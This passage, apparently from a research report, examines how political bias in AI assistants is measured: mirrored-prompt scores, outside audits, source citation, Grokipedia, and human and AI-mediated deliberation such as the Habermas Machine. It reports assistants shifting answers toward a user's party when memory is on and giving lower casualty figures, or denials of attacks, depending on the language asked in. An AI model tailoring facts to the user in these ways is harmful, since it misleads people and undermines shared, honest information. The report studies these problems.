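OpenAI's older models had bias scores of up to 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most. Edwards (2025) complains in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that OpenAI never defines bias. OpenAI's list of faults amounts to a working definition, but it mostly describes how a model should behave towards the user, so an answer with a false casualty figure would not be penalized for the error itself.

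OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, up to 10% of the political responses could show bias. The test also leaves out web search and the choice of sources, where slant on contested facts may matter most.

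Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave each model it tested 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two responses had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

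| Model | When reported | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | November 2025 | 66% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2025 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 97% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 98.3% |
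| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

The Mythos scores are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, and the last row is from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). Small differences between rows mean little. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that a minor change to the grading software had shifted the scores of earlier models. The 2025 comparison also put Claude at an advantage, because Claude ran with standing instructions that told it to be even-handed, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. (The two Mythos models had no such instructions either, so their scores are a purer measure of the models themselves.)

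### Whether a developer can grade its own model

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, and it checked whether other graders would reach the same verdicts as Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of individual judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Claude's high marks therefore probably don't come from the grader simply favoring its own company's models. The grader also ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above Claude.

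Graders can agree and still be wrong, however. Claude and GPT-5 learned from much of the same kind of text, so they could miss the same things, and human graders who disagree may be noticing something real. The two models also disagreed most about Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, this was mainly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only observed that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs.

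A bigger problem is that the same company defines neutrality, trains its model to fit that definition, and then writes the test. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A high score on Anthropic's test is good evidence that this training worked, but much weaker evidence that Republicans and Democrats would both accept the answers, because the test does not involve asking them.

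The best remedy is for outsiders to rerun the test, but a rerun has to be large to be convincing. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, wrote 36 mirrored pairs of its own and had a model from another company judge the responses. The two Claude models it tested passed on 34 to 36 pairs. Even a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%, so these results are consistent with Anthropic's 99% but don't confirm it.

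Mirrored requests are also a weak test on contested facts because the evidence may not be symmetrical. Suppose a tester asks a model for one essay arguing that Pratt's missing votes showed fraud and another arguing that they didn't. An honest model could offer plenty of evidence in the second essay but almost none in the first. A grader looking for evidence of similar strength could mark it down for being accurate. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure that. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user of a position, which reveal little about how a model handles disputed evidence.

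### Why the tests reach different verdicts

Independent tests disagree about which models are slanted. In 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions. The Decoder reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers and 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's contained only left-leaning arguments. Models with a conservative reputation, including Grok, also leaned left. Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased* reports that Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

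The Post's method probably exaggerates the slant because it limited answers to 30 words, and a model with room for only one argument will look one-sided. GPT-5.5 includes both sides much more often in longer answers. But the limit can't explain all of the slant, because Gemini included both sides within 30 words.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a less worrying result. Before Sweden's election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. They compared the positions in these texts with those of the parties in parliament. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle. GPT mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

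| Test | What it measures | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) | Slant that American readers perceive | Most left-leaning | Close to neutral | Second most left-leaning |
| Anthropic (2025) | Equal help with mirrored requests | 89% | 97% | 96% |
| Washington Post (2026) | Arguments in very short answers | 80% left-leaning only | Mostly both sides | Left-leaning |
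| Chalmers (2026) | Distance from Sweden's parties | Mostly neutral | Near the middle | Deviates on three issues |

Only Gemini does well in every row. The tests disagree partly because they used different model versions and partly because they measure different things. A model that writes equally good essays for both parties can still take one side when a user asks what to think. A model can also be centrist by Swedish standards and seem left-wing to Americans, whose parties disagree about public healthcare in ways that Sweden's don't.

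None of these tests can identify slant on a contested fact without a separate check of the evidence. The Post counted arguments and the Chalmers team compared positions with party platforms, so an accurate answer that happened to help one side would look the same as a biased one.

### Answers that change with the user

Audits usually send questions from a blank account, but many people use assistants that remember earlier conversations. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested the effect of this memory with 160 ChatGPT users in five states during the last days before the midterms. Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being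 told which answers were personalised.

With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average, though the results are preliminary. ChatGPT gave an outright voting recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone and concluded that the slant came from what the answers emphasised, so a test of wording or a count of citations would have missed it.

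The language of a question can change the facts in an AI's answer. For *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2024), Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked about Israeli strikes on Palestinians in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes on Kurds in Turkish and Kurdish. The estimates were on average 34% lower (plus or minus 11 percentage points) in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. The output was sometimes a denial that an attack had taken place, which widened the gap further.

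Both numbers may be wrong. Steinert and Kazenwadel examined Arabic news coverage and concluded that the model often failed to connect a strike with its reported toll. It may have given the toll of a more famous attack, or a running total for the whole war. People who read only one of the languages would have no reason to suspect an error.

A simplified test of GPT-4 showed the same trend, but both models are long out of date. Current assistants can search the web, which might correct the number. It could also make the problem worse, because a question in Hebrew tends to bring up Hebrew pages. A repeat of the test would need to ask about the same strikes in both languages, with search on and off, and compare each answer with the best available record of that strike. In newer models, the slant on China's sovereignty claims and human rights record depends more on whether people ask in English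 or Chinese than on whether the model is American or Chinese.

An assistant that adapts to its users in these ways could be popular with both sides without getting them to accept the same claims. If an Israeli were content with 66 and a Palestinian with 100, both would report being satisfied in a survey, even though they had accepted different statements. Anyone who measures acceptance therefore has to show both groups the same answer.

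### Which sources AI search cites

Kai-Cheng Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analysed 65,000 responses by search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% of their 366,000 citations were to news sources. The models concentrated their news citations on a few outlets and clearly favoured left-leaning ones, though they rarely cited outlets with low credibility. The AI notes on X in Li and Bakker's experiment cited a similar mix of sources.

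Yang also found that neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news sources significantly affected which responses users preferred. Asking users whether an answer was good is therefore a poor way to detect slant in its sources.

In a later audit, NewsGuard put election questions to seven chatbots. Of their 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but had partisan backing, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The Politico magazine article that presented the audit warned of "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

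The percentage does not show how many of the cited claims were false or which party they helped. NewsGuard also sells reliability labels that would address the problem it describes. But hardly anyone would defend the failure to name the sites' backers, since readers can discount a partisan source only if they know it is partisan.

A list of citations can't show whether a model chose left-leaning outlets for their politics or because they had the best article on the subject, but an experiment can. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models rate their agreement with short texts and varied only the supposed author. The ratings were lower when the supposed author was Chinese, even for the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Researchers could test news the same way, by showing a model one article under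 Fox News's name and then under CNN's. If the model rated one version as more trustworthy, the outlet's name would be the cause.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, shows how much the choice of sources can matter. Musk launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers biased towards the left.

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared nearly all of the original Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Much of Grokipedia's text closely followed Wikipedia's, but articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed more than others. Grokipedia also cited far more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or have blacklisted. It cited sites such as InfoWars, which promotes conspiracy theories, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, dozens of times.

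Musk's supporters could object that the first comparison is circular, because it uses the judgments of Wikipedia's editors to show that Wikipedia has better sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis partly answer this with quality ratings from outside researchers, which gave the same result. Stormfront is also an easy case, since most conservatives would reject it as a source on almost anything except itself.

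Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi compared about 17,800 pairs of articles in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025). Grokipedia's articles were longer and had fewer references per word. Those that differed sharply from Wikipedia's cited news sources that were further to the right, especially in articles on politics, history and religion.

This shows that the two encyclopedias differ in a consistent direction, but not which of them is slanted. If Wikipedia's sources lean too far left, a shift to the right could be a correction. To find out, someone would have to check the claims on which the two disagree against evidence that neither used. These comparisons also describe Grokipedia soon after its launch, and Grok can rewrite it at any time.

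### What would count as unbiased

People can agree on all of these measurements and still disagree about whether an assistant is biased, because they have different ideas of what an unbiased assistant would do. They disagree most when one side's outlets report a subject more reliably than the other's.

Suppose a search on a contested fact returns 100 articles, and the assistant will cite 10 of them. Outlets that the left trusts published 70 of the articles, of which 60 are accurate. Outlets that the right trusts published the other 30, of which 10 are accurate.

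| Rule for choosing ten articles | From the left's outlets | From the right's outlets | Accurate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random from each side | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Ten at random from the accurate ones | 8.6 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Five accurate ones from each side | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Citing both sides equally without checking quality produces a list in which four of the ten articles are inaccurate. Citing accurate articles without regard to side produces a list that a conservative would see as heavily slanted. The last rule, citing five accurate articles from each side, avoids both problems, but it only works if each side has that many and the assistant can recognise them. It also doesn't guarantee equal support for both positions, since all ten articles may reach the same conclusion.

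Supporters of equal citation can argue that nobody has the standing to say which side's outlets are more reliable. Fact-checkers, academics and AI developers have their own political views, and their ratings influence what assistants show to a great many people. If those ratings are slanted, the slant will look like a concern for quality and will be hard to remove. Equal citation limits the harm from slanted ratings. It may also persuade more people, because readers may ignore an answer that cites none of their own side's outlets.

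The opposing argument is that equal citation rewards inaccuracy. A faction could publish nothing but rumours and still be sure of half the citations. There is also some evidence that low-quality news isn't evenly divided, and it doesn't depend on experts. Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 election, in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024). Conservative users shared more links to low-quality sites, even when groups made up only of Republicans had judged the sites' quality. A neutral rule applied to those users would have had unequal results. (This concerns what people shared on one platform in 2020, so it can't settle whether a particular conservative article is wrong.)

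Anthropic wrote in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it wants Claude's answers to be "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced". On many questions, an answer can be all three. But where the evidence clearly favours one side, giving both sides equal weight makes an answer less accurate.

A more defensible standard is to treat equal evidence equally, whatever mix of citations results. Researchers can test this by swapping the names of outlets or parties and seeing whether the answer changes, without first deciding which side is right. Someone must still judge whether two pieces of evidence are equally good, and hostile groups may disagree about that too. But that dispute would be about methods, such as how a survey chose its households, and they have a better chance of resolving it than a dispute about whose newspapers to trust.

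Under this standard, when several sources are equally good, an assistant can still cite the one a sceptical reader is most likely to trust, such as the Trump administration's prosecutor on the Los Angeles rumour. For the death toll in Gaza, it might find no equally good source that most Israelis trust. It would then have to give the best estimate anyway and explain how the researchers made it.

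## Human deliberation on contested facts

Liberals and conservatives can correct each other's factual errors without AI, at least when they are paid for accuracy and nothing reminds them of their parties. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, asked 2,400 Americans to read a NASA chart of Arctic sea ice and forecast the amount of ice in 2025. The long-term trend was downward, and NASA's projection was below the last point on the chart. But people often give the last point too much weight and expect an increase. At the start, 60.6% of conservatives and 74.1% of liberals correctly forecast a decline.

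The researchers recruited equal numbers of liberals and conservatives through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and put them in groups of 40. In the mixed groups, people made a forecast alone, then had two chances to revise it, each time after seeing the average forecast of four other members. In the comparison groups, people could also revise twice but never saw anyone else's forecast. People earned more money for more accurate forecasts, up to $2.50.

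The mixed groups came in three versions, with 12 groups in each. One version showed only the average. Another added the Democratic donkey and the Republican elephant at the bottom of the screen, and the third showed whether each of the four others was liberal or conservative.

When people saw only the average, 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals ended up forecasting a decline, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service. The two sides had converged on the right answer. In the comparison groups, the share of correct forecasts rose by only 3.1 percentage points among conservatives and 4.7 among liberals.

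### How much the party logos mattered

Guilbeault and colleagues report that both kinds of political cue reduced learning and kept the camps apart on whether the ice would shrink. But the cues made little difference to how far conservatives' forecasts were from NASA's projection of 4.04 million square kilometres. These results are less dramatic than Centola's statement to Penn Today that the improvements "vanished completely" when the logos appeared.

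| What people saw | Fall in conservatives' average error (million km²) | Fall in liberals' average error (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Average and party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Average and the others' ideology | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Nobody else's forecast | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Conservatives improved by almost the same amount in all three versions (0.57, 0.56 and 0.57). Only the version without cues beat the comparison groups at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05, against 0.12 for each of the others), but with such similar improvements, this is little evidence that it worked better. Liberals seem to have done better with cues than without, though one group with unusually bad forecasts pulls down the 0.26 for the version without cues.

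The three versions also ran in different periods, so people were not randomly assigned to see the logos. A smaller follow-up with 677 people is less affected by this problem. Everyone saw forecasts from the same four invented peers, two supposed conservatives who expected more ice and two supposed liberals who expected less. Half of the setups labelled the peers' politics. Without labels, significantly more conservatives switched to the right direction than to the wrong one, but this did not happen with labels. Liberals improved with or without labels.

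Fair evidence suggests that knowing who holds a view makes some people less willing to learn from it, and weak evidence suggests that a logo is enough to eliminate learning. The first effect extends beyond political questions. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people turned to the politically like-minded for help with tasks unrelated to politics, even when others were more accurate.

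### Groups from a single party

In 2019 Becker, Centola and Ethan Porter ran a similar experiment with groups made up only of Democrats or only of Republicans. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) lists the experiment's eight questions, some of which are in the table below.

| Question | Correct answer | Who gave higher estimates |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency | 4.9% | Republicans |
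| Military share of federal spending in 2016 | 15% | Democrats |
| Change in the number of unauthorised immigrants from Mexico, 2007–2016 | −27.8% | Republicans |
| US soldiers killed in Iraq, 2003–2011 | 4,486 | No clear difference |

Individual beliefs became 35% more accurate after people saw their fellow partisans' answers, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs also moved closer together, although the two groups had no contact with each other.

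This happens because people who start closer to the truth tend to revise less. Suppose four Republicans put the unemployment rate at 5%, 9%, 11% and 15%, for an average of 10%, and the lowest guess is closest to the truth. If they all move halfway to the average, it stays at 10% and is no more accurate. If the person who said 5% stays put and the other three move halfway, the average falls to 9.4%. To check for this pattern, researchers correlate the size of each person's revision with the size of their initial error, after adjusting for how far the person was from the others' average. A positive correlation means that the less accurate people moved more than their distance from the group would explain.

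In the climate study, Guilbeault and colleagues also ran five all-conservative groups, in which the share of correct forecasts rose from about 59% to 71%. They found no significant improvement, but with only five groups, the exact version of the test they used can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if every group improves. These conservatives probably did learn something from each other, though they ended up well short of the 88% in mixed groups.

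I think this is enough to reconcile the studies.

A single-party group can become more accurate because some members start close to the truth and the others move towards them. On a question that one party tends to get wrong, a mixed group has more of these well-informed members than a group from that party alone.

However, exchanging estimates doesn't always help. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the initial estimates are spread and on whether a few people have most of the influence. In the climate study everyone had exactly four contacts, unlike on social media, where one account can reach millions.

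An early attempt to run such exchanges with simulated partisans did not go well. Chuang and colleagues had ChatGPT play Democrats and Republicans in groups of 35. In the best setup, the simulated groups' average error fell by 7.6% of the true value, compared with 33.2% for the human groups. When the prompt described each character only as "a typical Democrat" or "a typical Republican", the gap between the parties ran in the opposite direction to the real one. Newer models may do better, but anyone using them this way would first need to check them against real people.

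### Averaging the judgments of a balanced crowd

Hostile groups can also produce an accurate answer without anyone changing their mind. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) took 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and the opening sentence or so. The researchers then averaged the ratings of small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

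The professionals' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. All three professionals put an article in the same category (such as true, misleading or false) only 49.3% of the time. When raters could see who had published the article, a balanced crowd of eight correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than the professionals' 0.62 with each other. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66.

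This comparison somewhat favors the crowd. It compares the crowd with the average of three professionals but compares the professionals with each other one at a time, and an average contains less random error. If a fourth professional correlated at 0.62 with each of the other three, their correlation with the three's average would be about 0.72. The crowd therefore probably did a little worse than a fourth professional would have. That is still remarkable, given that crowd members spent about 36 seconds on each article and ten ratings cost roughly $0.90 in total.

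The crowd did worse where the professionals disagreed. When 26 people's ratings were used to sort articles into true and not true, the results matched the professionals' majority verdict for 82.6% of the articles on which the professionals were unanimous and 74.2% of the rest. Individual raters were often wrong, but the method works because their errors partly cancel out, including errors from opposing political biases.

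An average can be accurate because opposite biases cancel, so its accuracy doesn't show that either group accepts it. Suppose a war has killed 75,000 people, and one camp's average estimate is 40,000 while the other's is 100,000. The equally weighted average is 70,000, which is much closer to the truth than either camp's figure, but neither camp believes it. The biases also have to be roughly equal in size for the average to be this accurate. If the second camp had estimated 80,000, the average would be 60,000, which is less accurate than the second camp's own estimate.

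Averaging a balanced crowd's ratings always produces a score, so nobody can veto the result. Community Notes, by contrast, showed no note when its raters deadlocked over Spencer Pratt's votes.

Allen and colleagues argue that nobody can accuse a balanced crowd of liberal bias, which matters because 70% of Republicans in one survey thought fact-checkers were biased. But people may not prefer a crowd to experts. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Republicans rated juries of experts as more legitimate than juries of ordinary people, though they rated the expert juries lower than Democrats did. Republicans saw lay juries as more legitimate when the juries were larger, better qualified or able to discuss the case.

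Discussion may also make the average more accurate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), small groups met face to face and agreed on answers. The average of several independent groups' answers was more accurate than the average of a large crowd. The questions tested general knowledge, though, so participants had no side to defend.

### Briefing material that both sides have checked

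People in these experiments mostly exchanged numbers or ratings. In a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, participants also work from shared evidence. Organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss an issue, and then survey them again. Participants get briefing material before the discussion. Experts and advocates from opposing sides review it first, so each side can object to a misleading figure or a missing argument. Participants then talk in small moderated groups and question panels of experts who disagree. They answer the surveys privately and don't have to agree on a joint text, so changes in their answers are reasonable evidence of changes in belief.

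Robert Luskin, Ian O'Flynn, Fishkin and David Russell studied a 2007 deliberative poll in Omagh, Northern Ireland, where Catholic and Protestant parents spent a day discussing the future of local schools. The parents learned about education policy and came to see the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. That is encouraging in a town where a bomb had killed 29 people less than nine years earlier. But parents from both communities want good schools, and they could learn about school policy without giving up any belief about who was to blame for the violence.

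Stanford University's online deliberation platform has an automated moderator that manages the queue of speakers and encourages quiet participants to talk. This makes it cheaper to run many groups, but people from the opposing sides still have to check the briefing material.

Citizens' Initiative Reviews provide better evidence about factual belief, and about people who did not take part in the deliberation. Oregon has written these reviews into law for some ballot measures. A panel of 20 to 24 voters, selected at random but balanced by demographics, spends four or five days questioning independent experts and advocates for and against a measure. It then writes a one-page guide with its main factual findings and the best arguments on each side.

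Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, combined experiments on 13 such guides from five states. The researchers randomly varied what 10,872 voters read before judging whether factual claims about the measures were true or false. Reading the guide raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points, from 44%, though the article also gives a figure of about 60% for readers of the guide, which would mean a larger gain. Democrats and Republicans improved by about the same amount, and the researchers found no sign that people accepted only the facts that suited their party.

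Readers of the guides did significantly better on 33 of the 69 claims that had enough respondents for a reasonable test, and significantly worse on 3. After a correction for the number of tests, 21 of the improvements and none of the declines remained significant.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from having both sides' advocates in the room, because nobody compared the guide with an identical text that lacked this history. Part of the gain may come from clear writing, since official voter guides often use technical language. People who read only the panel's guide got 50% of the answers right, compared with 44% for those who read only the official guide. But voters with more faith in citizens' ability to deliberate gained more, which suggests that the guide's origin matters to some readers.

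### Why a war or a disputed election would be harder

Most of these experiments gave people good reasons to be accurate and few reasons to defend their side. The forecasters in the climate study earned more for better answers. The researchers also didn't tell them that the correct answer came from NASA, to avoid distrust of the agency. In real disputes, distrust of the source is often the main obstacle.

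Payment alone can greatly change how partisans answer factual questions. In *Do you really believe that?*, about 15% of Republicans vehemently rejected the statement that temperatures have risen over the past century, and about 30% of Democrats strongly rejected any link between an area's racial make-up and its crime rate. When participants instead estimated the actual figures for money, these extreme groups disappeared. Some partisans may therefore know the facts better than they admit, and paid experiments could make public agreement look easier to reach than it is.

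The results may not last either. Guilbeault and colleagues used a single question and did not check a month later whether anyone still expected the ice to shrink. Gastil and colleagues did not follow the same voters over time. They expect the reviews to work best on mistaken beliefs that have not yet become ideological convictions. Beliefs about ballot measures on nursing or food labels are more likely to meet that condition than beliefs about the death toll in Gaza.

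All of this research also needed an agreed source for the correct answers. Researchers can score an estimate of the unemployment rate because both parties' economists would look up the rate in the same place. The death toll in Gaza has no such source, since some people would reject even the household survey.

### What an assistant could copy

An assistant could easily leave out party cues. It can report how many people accept an estimate without adding that most of them are Democrats, and it can describe a finding before saying which politicians have quoted it. But it should still say where the evidence comes from. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, naming the publisher slightly improved the crowd's agreement with the professionals. These aims conflict when the source is itself a political cue, as with a ministry run by Hamas. Describing the method before naming the source might help, although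 none of these studies tested that.

The assistant could also ask users for their own estimate before it answers, as in the experiments, and then show them other people's estimates. Asking for a probability would work better than asking for a yes-or-no answer. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public’s judgments of news veracity*, people of every political leaning were more likely to improve their judgments of news stories when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged yes-or-no answers. Someone who is 90% sure that a story is false can lower their estimate to 70% without having to say they were wrong.

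Jointly checked sources are the hardest part of human deliberation for an assistant to copy, because it can't consent on behalf of either side. It could draft a briefing and predict each side's objections, but advocates whom each side recognises would have to read the briefing and raise their own objections. That takes days, so it isn't practical for every rumour. It could be worthwhile for questions that millions of people ask repeatedly, such as how a war's death toll was counted, because one checked page could support many answers.

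## The Habermas Machine: AI-written group statements

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes a group statement and asks people who disagree with each other whether they accept it. The statement is meant to express what all the members of a discussion group can endorse. DeepMind tested the system in Britain in 2023 on policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system and a series of experiments with 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their account held that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

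### From private opinions to a group statement

Participants usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion and their reasons.
2. An LLM read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicted how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member had written.
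4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The system repeated steps 2 to 4 until it had several winners.
5. The participants rated and ranked these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's initial statement.
6. Each person privately wrote a critique of that statement.
7. The system used the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the participants ranked those too.
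8. Each person chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Suppose the question is whether to raise the minimum wage. Amir wants a large rise and thinks it would cost hardly any jobs. Beth wants a rise but worries about going too fast. Colin is against it because he thinks it would cost many jobs. To keep things short, the system writes only three candidates:

- **A:** The minimum wage should rise sharply, because this would cost hardly any jobs.
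- **B:** The minimum wage should rise gradually, and the government should watch what happens to jobs.
- **C:** The minimum wage should stay where it is, because raising it would cost many jobs.

The second model predicts these rankings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Beth | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Colin | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidates in pairs. B beats A by two votes to one because Beth and Colin prefer it, and beats C by two to one because Amir and Beth prefer it. A candidate that beats all the others wins, so the system returns B. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the method would use the sizes of the victories to break the cycle. Colin might then object in his critique that B ignores small firms, and the statement might be revised to include some help for them.

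The LLM that wrote the statements was a version of Chinchilla, an old DeepMind model from 2022, with extra training on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The smaller model learned from earlier participants' rankings. This training seems to have helped a lot, because the system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and larger model that was only prompted. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit the high endorsement mainly to the simulated election in steps 3 and 4.

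### How people responded

The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six, randomly choosing one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

This is a modest win over amateurs. The test had no critiques and the mediators couldn't talk to anyone, so it is weak evidence of how the system would do against a professional. The system did take only seconds, though, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

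A separate panel of 155 people judged the AI's statements to be clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

In three further experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the statement revised after critiques to the initial one in 68%, 64% and 66% of choices.

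The groups also became less divided. Before and after the session, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on each question. The researchers scored each group by the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, with increases between 5.9 and 9.3 points across the experiments. One person changing sides typically moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one extra person joining the larger side in every five discussions. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

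People endorsed statements much more often than they reported changing their minds. In 66.6% of cases, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30.1% of cases, and reported no change in 60.3%. Many people therefore seem to have found the group statement a better expression of what they already thought.

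Tessler and colleagues tested several other explanations for these results:

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People liked the AI's statements because they were longer (126 words against 105) | Adjust for length | People still endorsed the AI's statements more |
| People liked revised statements because they came later and took more effort | In 50 new groups, compare statements from a system that had read the critiques with statements from one that hadn't | People preferred the statements that used the critiques |
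| Seeing other people's opinions is enough to reduce division | Have 75 groups rate each other's opinions, with no group statements | Agreement did not change |
| People moved towards the majority because most of the statements they saw favoured it | Check whether groups that saw more such statements moved further | No significant relationship |

The second test is convincing. The first is less complete because the article reports the length adjustment for the endorsement ratings but not for the 56% figure, which may be partly due to length. In the third test, the groups that rated each other's opinions also wrote no critiques, so writing a critique might account for some of the difference.

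The AI may not have been essential either. In an exploratory analysis, views converged about as much when the group preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's. Convergence seems to depend on the group getting a statement it likes, whoever wrote it.

### What happens to minority views

Members disagreed at the outset in 77% of the discussions in the three main experiments. The initial majority gained members in 29–32% of discussions and the initial minority in 20–26%, so the process somewhat favoured majorities.

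Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight each member's opinion had in each group statement, using software that places texts on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements. That weight rose to 36% after the critiques.

That is reassuring about the averages, but the measure is rough, since people's positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of where they stood. A statement can also resemble the minority's opinions without the minority approving of it. The main results pool everyone in a group, so they don't show max-min agreement.

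*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that the voting rule doesn't guarantee the minority any influence. In the minimum wage example, if Beth had ranked A first, A would have beaten both other candidates by two to one, and the group would have received the statement Colin liked least.

They propose a rule that gives every subgroup veto power in proportion to its size. A coalition with 40% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than 60% of the possible statements. With five members and 16 candidates, one person alone could block their three least favourite. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, and found that the Schulze method sometimes picked statements that did badly by this standard.

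A proportional veto would protect minorities more reliably, but on a contested fact it would also let a minority block an accurate statement, as max-min agreement does. In an earlier version of the system, from 2022, DeepMind tried a rule close to max-min that counted only the most dissenting member.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

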